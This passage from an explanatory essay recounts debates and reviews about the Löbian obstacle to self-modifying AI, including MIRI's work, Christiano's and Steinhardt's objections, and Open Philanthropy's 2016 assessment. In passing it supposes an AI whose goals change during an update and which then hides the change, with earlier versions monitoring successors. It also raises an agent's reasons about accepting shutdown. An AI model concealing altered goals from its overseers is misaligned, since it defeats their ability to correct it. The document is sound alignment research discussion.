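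Fallenstein admitted a similar lapse during a debate on the forum LessWrong. The debate began in 2013 with *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Muehlhauser argued that theorists often leave easy discoveries unmade for decades. One of his examples was Christiano's probabilistic system, which nobody described until 2013 although the ideas behind it go back at least to the 1940s. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on program verification, replied that someone else had already explored almost every promising idea of his. He also complained that MIRI did not know the surrounding literature. Fallenstein conceded that participants in a MIRI workshop that July had run into trouble because they did not know Haim Gaifman's work on reasoning about unproved mathematical statements well enough. Steinhardt answered that he was more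 concerned about MIRI's failure to check its ideas against concrete examples.

Few academic logicians seem to have judged in print how original the problem was. The closest thing to such a judgment is a 2016 review of several MIRI papers by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to give. One of them, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in the prover HOL4, got only one outside reviewer because people with the right background were hard to find.

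That reviewer's report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). It calls systems that reason about themselves a "venerable topic". It was already "folklore" among specialists that a system needs some division into levels before it can soundly check its own proofs, and Bruno Barras had used large cardinals to supply the levels in 2010. In Fallenstein and Kumar's version, a formula that can be proved inside the embedded logic using n of these cardinals is true if n+1 of them exist.

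The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with seeing a possible connection to self-updating software, and with building the first working machinery for towers of any finite height in a general-purpose logic. The credit for seeing the connection may be too generous, since Milawa already replaced its own proof checker. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people worldwide could have started on such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a self-updating program, and they did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need.

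The reviewer was also satisfied with the paper's treatment of earlier work and noted that it mentions Turing, so at least that omission had been corrected by 2015.

### Do real programs run into the obstacle?

In a comment on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Steinhardt also called interest in the obstacle misguided. He pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why an AI should be different. Programmers also prove facts about programs all the time, even though Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for every program.

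Fallenstein replied that Rice's theorem is a poor comparison because it allows methods that work on many useful programs, whereas the Löbian obstacle concerns the very successor the agent wants to build. Christiano agreed that human reasoning gives grounds for optimism about finding a solution, but said that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

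Steinhardt then described a method that an AI could use if it wanted to replace the procedure that chooses its actions and to verify that, from some point on, the new procedure would always yield more utility than the old one.

1. Divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups.
2. Draw an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second.
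3. Check the property for every path through the resulting diagram, which a computer can always do because the diagram is finite.

The diagram includes every path that the program could follow, though it may also include some that the program never would. A property that holds for every path in the diagram therefore holds for the program. Some safe procedures will fail the check, but the AI chooses the replacement, so it can choose one that is easy to verify.

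This method avoids Löb's theorem because it examines what the new procedure does without relying on what it proves. The method resembles approving a successor that adds and multiplies two numbers before writing them down. Fallenstein objected that it does not extend to a long series of successors. The first AI cannot trace the behaviour of the millionth, which the 999,999th will design using principles the first does not understand. The first AI can only argue that each AI builds safe successors because each reasons correctly about the next, and this argument needs the soundness premise.

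Steinhardt also suggested requiring a proof of safety with every modification. Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from this design and that it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Another participant gave the example of an AI that controls a robotic arm in a box containing baking ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible probability of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite its own code, including the module, if the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would really reject a proposal to replace one sorting routine with a faster one.

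The answer depends on what the module requires. If it requires a proof that the button will never be pressed, and its later decisions will also rest on proofs, it cannot use the general argument to approve the new routine. It also cannot use that argument to approve leaving the code alone, since the unchanged AI will act on proofs too. If the module requires only a low probability that the button will be pressed, as in the example, Löb's theorem does not stop it from approving both. It then needs a way to estimate how reliable its later vetoes will be, and most work on probabilistic self-trust tries to provide one.

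The obstacle can also affect an agent that is not considering a rewrite. Suppose someone offers an agent $10 to shut itself down. If the agent cannot establish that its later choices will be good, it has no obvious reason to refuse.

### Billions of changes or tens

Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that it is reliable enough for self-modification. If a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small modifications, without changing its values, Fallenstein expected that it would either end up with different values, stop working, or realise that it could not be confident enough to make most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for studying proofs, which is that a proof from true axioms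 leaves no chance of failure, while the chances of failure left by testing accumulate over many changes.

The acceptable risk per change depends on how many changes there are. If failures are independent and the total risk has to stay below 1%, each of a billion changes can carry a risk of only about 1 in 100 billion. With ten changes, each can carry a risk of about 1 in 1000, which testing might achieve.

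In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that the relevant number of changes is in the "tens" at most. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's productivity by more than 13, and by then the system is so much better at designing AI that its earlier work is obsolete. An AI can collect small changes until together they would raise its productivity by 30%, then test them as a package. Waiting reduces its speed by less than a quarter, since even at the end of the wait it is working at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had.

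Putting a million changes into one package does not make any of them safer. Christiano replies that ordinary software updates also contain many small changes without being certain to fail, and that related changes tend to fail together, so treating their risks as independent exaggerates the danger. The most worrying error is also unusual, because it would have to leave the system working almost exactly as intended while changing its goals and giving it a reason to hide the change. Christiano expects such errors to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general, and expects earlier versions of a system to catch many of them by monitoring their successors. He offers no measurements to support these engineering judgments.

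Christiano also has a more general argument. Suppose an agent A shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. Then A can estimate the value of a future that contains a successor B as well as we can. If B has the same goals, A will correctly see that B's existence tends to be good, and will build B when the benefits outweigh the risks. Christiano concludes that a human-level AI could solve the problem itself, so people can work on something else in the meantime.

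The assumption that A's estimates are as good as ours, even about reasoners like A, already contains much of this conclusion. Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, but doubts that a formal licence to build successors would help to explain it. People trust themselves as far as their record justifies, without an axiom that their beliefs are true. They treat their own opinion like a wise colleague's, as evidence that further information can override. For example, if X is the statement "I assign X a probability below 50%", someone who discovers that they give X a probability of 49% can change their mind and accept X.

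Another worry is that designers might leave out a valid form of reasoning. An AI that regards it as a mistake would build successors that also reject it, so the gap would become permanent. Christiano thinks that an effective reasoner would adopt any form of reasoning that leads to accurate predictions, including one its designers left out.

### A finite universe

Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that defining AI systems using only finite sets, which are adequate for a finite universe, avoids the mathematical problems of infinite sets. This would avoid the Löbian obstacle in the same way as a Gödel machine's finite lifetime, but with the same drawback that the obvious calculation is to run the successor's entire search in advance.

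A parent often builds a successor because the successor can search further, so the parent may not have the resources for that calculation. The parent still needs a shorter argument that the search will not go wrong.

Hibbard also thinks it is difficult to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, and proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure instead. This is close to Christiano's approach, and it raises Fallenstein's question of whether the estimates can be accurate enough for a long series of changes.

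### Changing the definition of trust

A later proposal on LessWrong accepts Löb's theorem but attributes the obstacle to a bad definition of trust. It distinguishes what an agent can prove in a logic L from the further assumption that L correctly describes the world. A chess program, for example, follows the rules of chess without containing a statement that they are the right rules. If one agent can trust another only by proving that all of the other's assumptions are correct, then by Löb's theorem an agent cannot even trust itself. The proposal takes this result as a sign that the definition is wrong, and proposes that an agent trusts another if it assumes that whatever the other proves in L is true. Two agents that both assume this can trust each other's proofs without a hierarchy.

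Commenters mainly objected that this restates the obstacle. An agent that assumes L is sound uses a stronger logic than L. Like a parent in the 2013 draft's hierarchy, it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in L, but not one that also assumes L is sound.

One could also fix the highest level of an AI's reasoning and let the AI change everything below it. Current self-improving systems that cannot alter the tests for their successors do something similar. Someone suggested this to Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, and asked whether the Löbian obstacle was really central. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results could be strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than have an agent prove that each of its actions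 is safe.

But Demski doubted that a fixed top level would be enough if nobody understands the algorithm a learning system has found. Such a system might contain a part that works as an agent with its own views about self-improvement, and the designers could not rule this out just by fixing the level above it.

### What the problem was for

In the 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deny that the difficulty would prevent anyone from building a real AI, and they do not think their formalism would suit one. Yudkowsky defends the work by comparing it to chess. A program that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from a practical chess computer. But someone who can't describe even the unlimited program must be confused about chess, and will not get far with the practical one. In the same way, the obstacle is a precise example of standard methods failing when an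 agent reasons about itself, and it gives researchers something definite to fix.

The comparison assumes that real self-modifying agents will approximate an ideal reasoner roughly as chess programs approximate a complete search of the game. Yudkowsky admits that this is not certain. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, whose reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper were published anonymously, found it unlikely and doubted that the obstacle would matter for practical AI. One expected that a system that judged its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use would not have the problem, but added that anyone who finds the case open-and-shut "has probably not seriously engaged with the argument in favor". The other expected AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics. Christiano and Steinhardt were among the four advisers, so these reviews may not be independent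 of the earlier debate.

Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisers that MIRI's theoretical research would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which supports the advisers' doubts. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, though it called its judgment of the research's relevance tentative.

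Soares, MIRI's director at the time, accepted much of this criticism. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), he wrote that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, and that building it out of theorem provers is "in no way the goal". MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims about what programs do.

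The second reviewer suggested easier ways around the obstacle, such as adding enough soundness axioms for a large finite number of successors, or letting an AI improve only certain components. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it did not help. He said that adding axioms would treat a symptom, whereas MIRI wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning fail when the reasoner is part of what it reasons about. He also argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that doesn't work. Christiano's probability function is an exception, since its approximate description of itself is the only reason it works.

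Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two other questions. The first is how hard it will be to align smarter-than-human AI systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. He thought it would be harder than Open Philanthropy's advisers did. The second is whether basic research can change what kind of advanced AI people build first, and he was more optimistic about that than they were.
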